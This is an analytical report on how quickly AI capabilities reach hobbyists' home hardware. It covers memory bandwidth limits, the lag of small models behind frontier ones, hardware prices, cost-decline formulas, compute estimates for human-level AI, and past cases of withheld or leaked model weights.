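Memory bandwidth is how much data memory can deliver each second. *NVIDIA vs. AMD vs. Apple* (Vijey, 2026) lists a bandwidth of 273 GB/s for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. The computer has to read the whole model from memory for each token it produces. The 4-bit file of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is 4.9 GB, so the DGX Spark can produce at most 273 / 4.9 = 56 tokens a second. The 70-billion-parameter version is 43 GB, which lowers the limit to 6.3. Engadget cites measured speeds of 38 and 4.42 tokens a second, about 70 percent of the limit in both cases. Most people read about five to ten tokens a second, so the larger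 model writes slightly too slowly to keep up with a reader.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so the computer doesn't have to read all the weights each time. Quesma, a software company, compared two Qwen models on the same MacBook. The dense model, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, produced 18 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, produced 93. It still needed slightly more memory than the dense model, because any of its weights might be used for the next token and so all of them had to be kept in memory.

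For the largest models, memory size is a bigger obstacle than speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits each. Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip has a memory bandwidth of 1,200 GB/s, so it could in theory run the model at 23 tokens a second, which is comfortable for reading. But the computer has at most 512 GB of memory, far too little for all the model's weights.

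In another method, a small part of the model predicts several tokens ahead. The full model then checks these predictions together, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. This made Qwen3.8 27B about 72 percent faster on Willison's DGX Spark.

Tokens per second can be misleading, because some models write far more tokens than others to do the same job. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes asking the model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. At its default setting, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and a 3,223-token answer, which took 21 minutes. With reasoning switched off, it took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. The programmer who writes Pedal Assist Coding, a blog, found that Qwen3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, on some work.

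Reading a long prompt also takes time, and the speed depends more on the processor than on memory bandwidth. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, the Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to read the longest prompts with one large model. Two linked DGX Spark-type machines, running better-optimised software, took less than five. Such delays are a nuisance in conversation but matter less for jobs left running overnight.

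### The lag in August 2025

Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one graphics card with the best models of any kind. It drew a straight line through each group's scores over time and measured the average gap in months between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |
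| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |

Some individual cases are close to these averages. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. A little over seven months later, in July 2025, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74 percent and is small enough to run on an RTX 5090.

The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the Artificial Analysis index at the time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The longest lag came from LM Arena, the only measure based on users' preferences. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. But the small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

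Epoch AI probably overestimated the lag because it counted only models that fit entirely in VRAM. This excluded larger mixture-of-experts models that run tolerably with some of their weights in ordinary memory. Epoch AI expected that including them would shorten the lag only modestly.

### Small models in 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 27B in late February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives it 42 points on the company's index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August 2025, so the lag behind the medium setting was about six and a half months, although GPT-5 also had a higher setting.

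The two models reached the same score in different ways. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on multi-step tasks that involve using tools. On a test of how well models recall facts and avoid making up answers, it scored −42, against −10 for GPT-5. Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B did just as badly on that test. Artificial Analysis notes that smaller models generally recall fewer facts and that more reasoning can't make up for this. A hobbyist can partly compensate by letting the model search documents or the web.

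Epoch AI's own scale, the ECI, gives a longer lag for another model in the same series. The 35-billion-parameter version, which also fits on an RTX 5090, scores 144 according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page. Epoch AI's record of the frontier lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first closed model to score that high, on 31 March 2025, so the lag was nearly eleven months. The previous frontier model, o1, scored only about a point lower, and counting it as equal would make the lag fourteen months.

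The next small model seemed to catch up much faster. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives it 52 points on the index then in use. By the release date, GPT-5.5, which had scored 55 on a nearly identical version of the index (Artificial Analysis (2026)), had been out for 113 days. GPT-5.4, which had scored at least 51, had been out for 162 days. The lag on this index was between three and a half and five and a half months.

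Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point below both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a 1.7-trillion-parameter version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Ahmad Osman had forecast at a 2026 conference that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months (Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*). Judged by the index, that took two months from GLM-5.2's release.

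Qwen3.8 27B probably wasn't that good. It scores only 20 on the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, according to the company's *Qwen3.8 27B* page. That is well above the median of 11 for comparable models, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scores 36. Either Alibaba tuned its model for the older tests, or small models are worse at the less familiar tasks in the new index, or both.

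On 4 December 2026 Alibaba published a successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B. ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that it beats Qwen3.8 27B on most tests and that a quantized version runs on one graphics card. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about 19 GB. It uses 3 billion parameters per token, so it should also run several times as fast as the 27B model.

### Current machines and their prices

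The cheapest way to run these models at a good speed may be to buy an old data-centre card. Nvidia's Tesla V100 originally cost about $10,000, and a used one with 32 GB of VRAM now sells for around $700. TWiT's *Affordable AI* (2026) describes how Lon Seidman attached one to a mini PC with an external enclosure and added a fan, since the card has none. The whole system cost $1,500 to $2,000 and runs dense models of about 30 billion parameters at 30 to 46 tokens a second, with contexts of up to 96,000 tokens. Such cards can draw 250 to 350 watts under load, and setting one up takes some skill.

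Larger models need a machine with unified memory, in which the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool. This memory is usually slower than a graphics card's VRAM, but there is much more of it. GMKtec's EVO-X3 mini PC has 128 GB and can allocate up to 96 GB to the graphics processor. With 10 GB set aside for the cache and overhead, the rest can hold about 160 billion parameters at 4 bits. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) reports running a 125-billion-parameter model on the DGX Spark, which also has 128 GB.

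| Machine | Memory | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini PC with a used Tesla V100 | 32 GB of VRAM | $1,500–2,000 | September 2026 |
| Moginsok MG01 mini PC | 128 GB shared | $3,299 | October 2026 |
| GMKtec EVO-X3 mini PC | 128 GB shared | $3,800–3,950 | November 2026 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB shared | $4,699 | September 2026 |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 128 GB shared | $5,899 | November 2026 |
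| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro mini PC | 192 GB shared | $6,799 | November 2026 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB shared | $12,300 | November 2026 |

The GMKtec prices come from TechRadar's *Looking at a mini PC for local AI workloads?*, and the DGX Spark price comes from Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*. A DGX Spark costs more than nineteen years of a $20-a-month subscription to a closed model.

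The Mac Studio can run models that Tom's Hardware ranks near the top of the open-weight class, including a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 Flash. It could hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only at 2 bits per weight, which normally reduces quality more than 4 bits does. GMKtec says its 192 GB machine can run models of up to 300 billion parameters, according to TechRadar's *Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 mini PCs with 192GB RAM emerge* (2026). That is optimistic, because the graphics processor can use only 160 GB of the memory, and the weights of a model that size would take up 162 GB at 0.54 bytes each.

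These prices have been rising because data centres are buying so much memory that too little is left for other computers, a shortage that Tom's Guide's *Apple’s $2,899 MacBook PROLED hides a massive unified memory bottleneck* (2026) calls "RAMageddon". The Moginsok was the cheapest computer of its type in October, but according to TechRadar's *This $3,300 mini PC packs 128GB RAM to run 70B AI models*, it cost almost twice as much as similar machines had just over a year earlier. The DGX Spark's price rose from about $4,000 at its launch in October 2025 to $4,699 by the following May, according to Engadget's *AMD prices its Ryzen AI Halo PC at $3,999* (2026). In November Tom's Hardware found Dell's nearly identical machine, with a 4 TB drive, selling for $10,000. Even 32 GB of ordinary desktop memory cost $434, according to Engadget.

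Home computers reached the abilities of older institutional machines largely because components became cheaper. In 2026 hobbyists have depended almost entirely on better models instead. Someone who bought a 128 GB mini PC for about $1,700 in 2025 can now run much better models on it at no extra cost. A newcomer with $1,700 can no longer buy that machine, and so can no longer run a model that needs 128 GB. A lag measured at a fixed budget can therefore get longer even while models improve.

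### Open-weight is not the same as runnable at home

The leading open-weight models have become too large for home hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had about 200 GB of weights at 4 bits per parameter, enough to fill the memory of nine of the best gaming cards then on sale. Two years later, Kimi K3's weights would fill forty-four of the best cards available. Kimi K3 had seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, while the memory of the best gaming card had grown from 24 GB to 32 GB.

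So far, improvements in small models have made up for much of this. The table compares the best small model that Artificial Analysis had tested by each date with the best open-weight and closed models of any size. The index changed between dates, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date | Small enough for one card | Best open-weight | Best closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 | GLM-5.1, 51 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57 |
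| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B, 52 | GLM-5.3, 60 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B, 20 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |

The August scores for the two larger models come from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and Artificial Analysis (2026). From April to August, the small models stayed eight or nine points behind the best open-weight ones. In November they were 26 points behind. The gap grew partly because Moonshot's new model came out eleven weeks after Qwen3.8 27B, and partly because the tests were harder. On the harder tests in late October, before Moonshot published its weights, the best open-weight models scored 32, only 12 points ahead of Qwen3.8 27B.

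The ECI allows a fairer comparison of the lags because it uses a single scale. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were four to six months behind the closed frontier, and the small Qwen model was nearly eleven months behind. Waiting for a model that fits on a home graphics card therefore added roughly five to seven months. This estimate rests on a single small model, and the extra wait was shorter on the Artificial Analysis index.

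There is not yet good evidence that the home lag is growing faster than the open-weight lag. The home lag of eleven months is within the range of six to twelve that Epoch AI found in 2025. But small models seem to be falling further behind in factual knowledge and long tasks than in the skills that older benchmarks test, and larger models could increase that difference. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, considers models like Qwen3.8 "pretty close" to the hosted ones for everyday work such as coding and managing a calendar. A home model may therefore be almost current for summarising letters but a year or more out of date for carrying out a long research task.

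### Renting hardware by the hour

Hobbyists who rent hardware don't have to wait for a small model. A machine with eight H100 chips has enough VRAM for Kimi K2.6, which does not fit in the Mac Studio's memory. For the price of the Mac Studio, a hobbyist could rent such a machine for about 260 hours at Amazon's rate, or 545 hours at the market rate of $2.82 per chip per hour. At four hours a week, that would last one to two and a half years.

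Renting is often cheaper for small models too. A single H100 can run Qwen3.5 27B without quantization, and the $2,000 price of a V100 system would rent one for about 700 hours. For occasional use, buying output by the token costs even less. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8 27B at $3 per million output tokens, so the pelican that took Willison's computer 21 minutes would have cost about 8 cents. Owning a machine saves money mainly for people who would run it for much of the day.

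Vijey gives other reasons to own one, such as keeping sensitive data off other people's servers and avoiding usage limits. Someone planning a crime also has reason to avoid a cloud company that knows their payment details.

A hobbyist can also keep the weights at home and rent a machine to run them only when needed. Kimi K3's 1,400 GB of weights fit on the 2 TB drive that comes with GMKtec's mini PC.

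## Cost models of reaching a given capability

If companies stopped publishing weights, hobbyists who want a powerful model at home would have to wait until they could afford to train one. Researchers can estimate that wait from what it costs today to train a model with a given capability and how fast that cost is falling.

### Access and performance effects

Training gets cheaper because newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and because better algorithms need fewer operations to produce an equally good model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine both in one equation. If i dollars buy h(i) operations, and training with x operations gives performance a(x), then a developer who spends i dollars gets performance

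p = a(h(i))

Both h and a improve over time, so p rises even if i stays the same.

The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody had reached before.

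Suppose a capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A leading laboratory reaches that level first, followed by a mid-sized company and later an individual. By then the laboratory has a better model, so a capability can spread to everyone while the leader stays ahead.

Well-funded developers' lead over hobbyists shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so even a company with unlimited money can't do much better than a student. In direct competition, such as stock trading or a lawsuit, a very small lead may still be worth a lot.

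In its simplest form, the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions. The largest developers had been doubling their training budgets about every two years, widening their lead. They had also become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

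The assumption that people use only models they trained themselves matters most for hobbyists, because it rules out open-weight models. How long hobbyists wait for an open-weight model with a given capability depends on when someone decides to publish one and on the cost of running it, not on the cost of training it.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, also shortens the wait, but less abruptly. It takes much less training than learning only from ordinary text, so a company with a modest budget can get closer to a leading model than its own spending would otherwise allow. The access effect then comes partly from the leading company's spending on the stronger model.

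### A formula for the wait

Let C be what a capability costs today, b a hobbyist's budget, and f the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the capability costs C/fᵗ. The hobbyist can afford it when this equals b, so fᵗ = C/b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(C/b) / ln(f)

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and a hobbyist has $5,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 20,000 before the hobbyist can afford it. That takes about 9.0 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, 4.3 years if it falls by a factor of 10, and 2.4 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

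Most of the uncertainty in the wait comes from f, because the result is much less sensitive to the starting cost. If the model really cost $1 billion, the wait would be 2.1 years longer at f = 3, one year longer at f = 10, and about seven months longer at f = 60.

The formula also works for running costs. OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 running its model to get a record score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A hobbyist willing to spend $20 would have to wait 3.1 years if running costs fell fivefold a year, or 2.2 years if they fell tenfold.

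### Estimates of how fast costs fall

Published estimates of f differ so much mainly because some measure dollars and others measure operations, and because some cover training while others cover running a finished model.

| What gets cheaper | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy (dollars) | 2017–2021 | 3.8 |
| Training a model equal to GPT-3 (dollars) | 2020–2022 | 3.2 |
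| Pretraining a language model (operations) | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Running a model to get a fixed benchmark score (dollars) | 2024–2025 | 5–10 |
| Training a model to match an existing one by any method (operations) | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The pretraining figure covers only the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that better algorithms halved the operations needed about every eight months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) combines this rate with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware, so the cost in dollars falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate the hobbyist with $5,000 would wait a little over seven years.

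Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated running costs in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying each model's price per token, taken from old price lists, by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They then compared models with similar scores. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Earlier studies found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but most measured the price per token. Newer reasoning models use more tokens per answer, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. The earlier studies also included the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

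Prices have fallen partly because competition has led companies to cut their profit margins. To remove this effect, *The Price of Progress* looks only at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes the remaining fall in prices, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms.

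The rate also depends on how good the model is. On GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. The study had only 21 prices for software engineering, too few to rule out no fall at all. Using a single value of f for every capability is therefore a rough simplification.

The estimate of a 60-fold yearly fall in the training computation needed to match an existing model comes from an informal analysis. It compares models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached the same level on Artificial Analysis's index. At each level, the analyst drew a line through the models that had set a new low for training operations and measured its slope. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. The rates for individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some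 lines connected only two models. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One critic pointed out that developers may have tuned the newer models for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to running. But the critic still expected the training computation needed for one level of ability to fall roughly thirteenfold over the next year. Two of Alibaba's models suggest an even faster rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training operations, which is equivalent to a reduction of about fortyfold a year.

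The figure of 60 is so much higher than 3 mainly because developers who are catching up also use methods that the pretraining figure leaves out. After pretraining, they fine-tune the model and reward it for correct answers. They also train it on text written by stronger models. They know that the target is reachable, and often roughly how the leader reached it.

A hobbyist can't count on the higher rates, because they depend partly on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and on research that other developers publish. If leading companies stopped publishing and prevented distillation, catch-up costs would probably fall more slowly, and a factor of 3 or 4 would be a better guess than 60.

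### The cost of retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 is a useful test of the formula because people have retrained it several times. OpenAI, which at first refused to release the full language model, trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. Andrej Karpathy has since written two free programs, llm.c and nanochat, that anyone can use to train a similar model on rented machines.

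| Date | Time and hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 24 hours on eight H100 chips | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours on eight H100 chips | $288 |
| January 2026 | 3 hours on eight H100 chips | $73 |

The 2024 cost is from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the October 2025 cost is calculated from the time and hourly price in Willison's *nanochat*. By February 2026 the record had fallen to 2.76 hours, according to a guide to the project hosted by Mintlify, which would cost about $66.

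Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The formula predicts a faster fall with any of the three values of f used above. Starting from $43,000, the cost would reach $73 after 5.8 years at f = 3, 2.8 years at f = 10, and 1.6 years at f = 60.

The cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year until 2024, and then ninefold in about a year and a half. Extrapolating the earlier rate to January 2026 would have given a cost of about $190, more than twice the real figure.

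Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the causes of the first part of the fall in cost. Between 2019 and 2024, hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy's version needed about a third as many operations, which together account for a thirtyfold fall. The remaining factor of two or so may have come from software that made better use of the chips. Better algorithms therefore cut the number of operations about threefold over five years, whereas the pretraining estimate would suggest a threefold cut every year. Since 2024, nearly all the improvement on a similar task, which programmers compete to finish fastest, has come from needing fewer operations.

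GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the cost of newer models. Few companies had reason to make such a weak model cheaper, and Karpathy's 2024 project aimed to reproduce GPT-2, not to find the cheapest way to match it. The slow fall in its cost also fits the finding that running costs fall more slowly for weaker models. On the other hand, nanochat only has to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, and people competing for the record may find shortcuts that help little with anything else.

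### Whether small budgets catch up

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with small budgets will eventually produce models almost as good as the leaders'. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss is better. They use the formula

L(x) = 1.7 + 1070 x^(−0.155)

where x is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of training gets the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in x removes only about 30 percent of the loss above this floor, so every further improvement costs more and achieves less.

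One cost model compares two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. DeepMind used about that many to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so a specialised model can be important without being expensive. The first developer never spends more than $1,000, while the second increases its budget by a factor of 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, which make each dollar go 3.9 times further every year.

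The difference in loss grows, peaks and then shrinks. With these values, the paper's formula gives a peak at a little over three years, but Murray gives roughly five in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*. Jayson Lynch, who worked on the study, told Murray, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

But the same assumptions imply that the small developer falls behind by a growing amount of time. The table uses the paper's values in the formula for the wait.

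| Year | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Wait until $1,000 buys what the leader has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14.0 years |

The small developer's wait to match the leader's model grows by ln(3.57)/ln(3.92), or 0.93 years, for every year that the leader keeps increasing its budget. In year 15 the small developer's model predicts text almost as well as the leader's, but the small developer needs another fourteen years to match the leader's year-15 model exactly. That delay matters only if the remaining 0.03 difference in loss affects what the model can do. The leader also can't increase its budget at this rate for long, since by year 20 it would have to spend over $100 trillion. In the paper's model, the difference in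 loss changes very little if spending stops growing after five years.

Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run models to catch up much sooner. They assume that, with techniques such as distillation, a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Training a model nine times as large in the most efficient way takes about 81 times as many operations. The leader's effective training compute grows only about fourteenfold a year, so users with a fixed budget can soon run the best model available. This works only if someone else trains that model and lets others use or distil it.

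The evidence that cheaper or smaller models are catching up with the best ones is weak. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models at any price. Gundlach and colleagues also compared open-weight models by size, but the results were inconclusive, and the performance gap between small and large models may have stayed constant or grown.

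The paper's model also leaves out much of how developers now train AI. It assumes that AI models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for those that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. The paper also finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include all three researchers from *Meek Models*, concludes that the earlier result depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, the difference between rich and poor developers eventually disappears, because both approach the maximum. If it has no maximum, the difference usually disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log x), where x is again the amount of effective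 training.

To see where this limit comes from, suppose that after t years the leader has Bᵗ units of effective training and the small developer has Aᵗ. The logarithms of these amounts are t log B and t log A, and the difference between them keeps growing. If we take the logarithm again, the difference is constant at log(log B/log A). The two developers therefore stay a fixed distance apart on a measure that grows like log(log x), where x is effective training, and the leader pulls away on any measure that grows faster.

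Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. If a model fails each step of a long task with probability ε, the longest task it has an even chance of finishing has about 0.69/ε steps. The table shows hypothetical models from a small developer and a leader at two dates.

| | Small developer's error rate | Leader's error rate | Small developer's longest task | Leader's longest task |
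|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 0.1% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.001% | 693 steps | 69,000 steps |

The difference in accuracy on a single step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. Someone who checks an AI's work after every step would hardly notice the difference between the later models, but someone who wants to leave it working alone for a week would. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length. It estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

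Both papers assume that small developers benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms as the leaders. If leading companies keep their discoveries secret, small developers catch up more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues argue that measures with a maximum would still converge eventually, unless shared progress stopped completely. That could take a long time, and neither paper gives a date by which hobbyists would have a particular capability.

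For hobbyists, the choice of measure depends on the task. A phone can run a chess program that beats any human champion, so a better program would make no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. Some dangerous abilities work the same way, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model is good enough, the harm is possible, and falling costs will eventually bring such a model within reach of small budgets. But reaching a fixed level helps an attacker little against a defender with a better model. Task length may be the better measure there, which would fit the longer lags that AISI found on long simulated cyberattacks.

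### Human-level AI on a gaming PC

The cost formula assumes that costs can keep falling for as long as necessary. Steven Byrnes, who researches the risks of brain-like AI, has estimated how little computing a very capable system might eventually need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2023, he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate is for about three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known, to allow time for people to make it more efficient.

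Byrnes treats the human brain as an upper limit on the computing needed. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average, for a total of 10 to 100 trillion signals a second. If a computer needs one operation for each signal, it needs at most 100 trillion operations a second, compared with the 83 trillion an RTX 4090 can perform.

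He considers this generous, because a program that uses the brain's methods would not have to simulate its cells. He compares it to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is far faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He thinks this could save a factor of about 100, but admits he does not justify that number.

Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of useful information, which an RTX 4090 could read a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is about four times the card's 24 GB of VRAM, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

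Others expect human-level AI to need far more hardware. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s, although for a less demanding definition of human-level AI. In a comment on Byrnes's post, one reader objected that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, and is much less efficient with sparse signals like the brain's, where most connections are inactive at any moment. If that objection is right, comparing operations per second overstates what the card can do.

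A different reply is that the cost of running such an AI hardly matters if only a few companies can afford to train it. Byrnes is unsure how much training it would take. Becoming a competent engineer by age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of engineering work. If the same ratio held for AI, twenty gaming PCs could do the training in a year, provided they could share the work efficiently. But an estimate based on current language models puts the ratio at several hundred million, in which case training would take that many PC-years, which no hobbyist could afford.

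If the lower ratio is right, hobbyists could both train and run such an AI on ordinary hardware, and governments would have no small group of developers to regulate. Governments could still watch the few organisations able to train one if the higher ratio is right. Byrnes doubts that this would help for long, because he expects the weights to leak eventually, and fine-tuning a leaked model costs far less than training one from scratch. Good security might prevent or at least delay a leak, though.

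Neither ratio predicts when hobbyists will have human-level AI at home. In 2023 Byrnes was confident that an AI at von Neumann's level would require important new ideas, and how fast language models have become cheaper does not predict when someone will have those ideas. If he is right about the hardware, though, a hobbyist might already own a powerful enough computer by then.

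## Cases in which a model was held back, 2019 to 2026

Byrnes expects the weights of a powerful model to leak eventually. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model. Most other developers who held a model back kept control of its weights, so hobbyists had to wait until someone else trained an equivalent or the developer decided to release the original.

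### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only its smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It also withheld the training data and training code, and described the decision as an experiment.

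This approach became known as staged release. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text.

Other people had copied GPT-2 by then. OpenAI had described the model's design in a paper, and the training run cost only about $43,000. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version with free computing time from Google. He decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that they said performed about as well as GPT-2. They had used about $50,000 worth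 of free cloud computing. They argued that anyone with bad intentions and a similar budget could do the same.

A full-size equivalent was therefore free to download 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI published the original. At 16 bits per weight, the model took up 3 GB, so people could run it on an ordinary gaming card straight away.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The last stage of the delay, at least, held back very little. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available.

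### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020 but never published the weights. From June it sold access through an API, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. OpenAI gave three reasons for this: the income would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and a hosted service would let it cut off anyone who misused the model. GPT-3 was therefore held back only partly for safety, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep the weights.

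In a 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3-like models spread. About two years passed before an organisation that set out to replicate GPT-3 succeeded and published the result. Meta did so in May 2022 with OPT-175B, but gave the full-size weights only to researchers it approved. In July 2022 BigScience, a large volunteer collaboration, published BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. Cottier attributes much of the delay to the money and engineering skill that training at this scale required. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, whereas two graduates could copy GPT-2 with free cloud credits.

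DeepMind, which had the money and the engineers, seems to have had a model stronger than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3. Hobbyists waited nearly 26 months for BLOOM, but hardly any of them could run it at home because its weights took up about 350 GB at 16 bits each.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially, and said these terms were meant to prevent misuse. Within days, someone had put the weights on BitTorrent, a network for sharing files directly between users. Someone else posted the download link on LLaMA's own GitHub page as a suggested change to the code.

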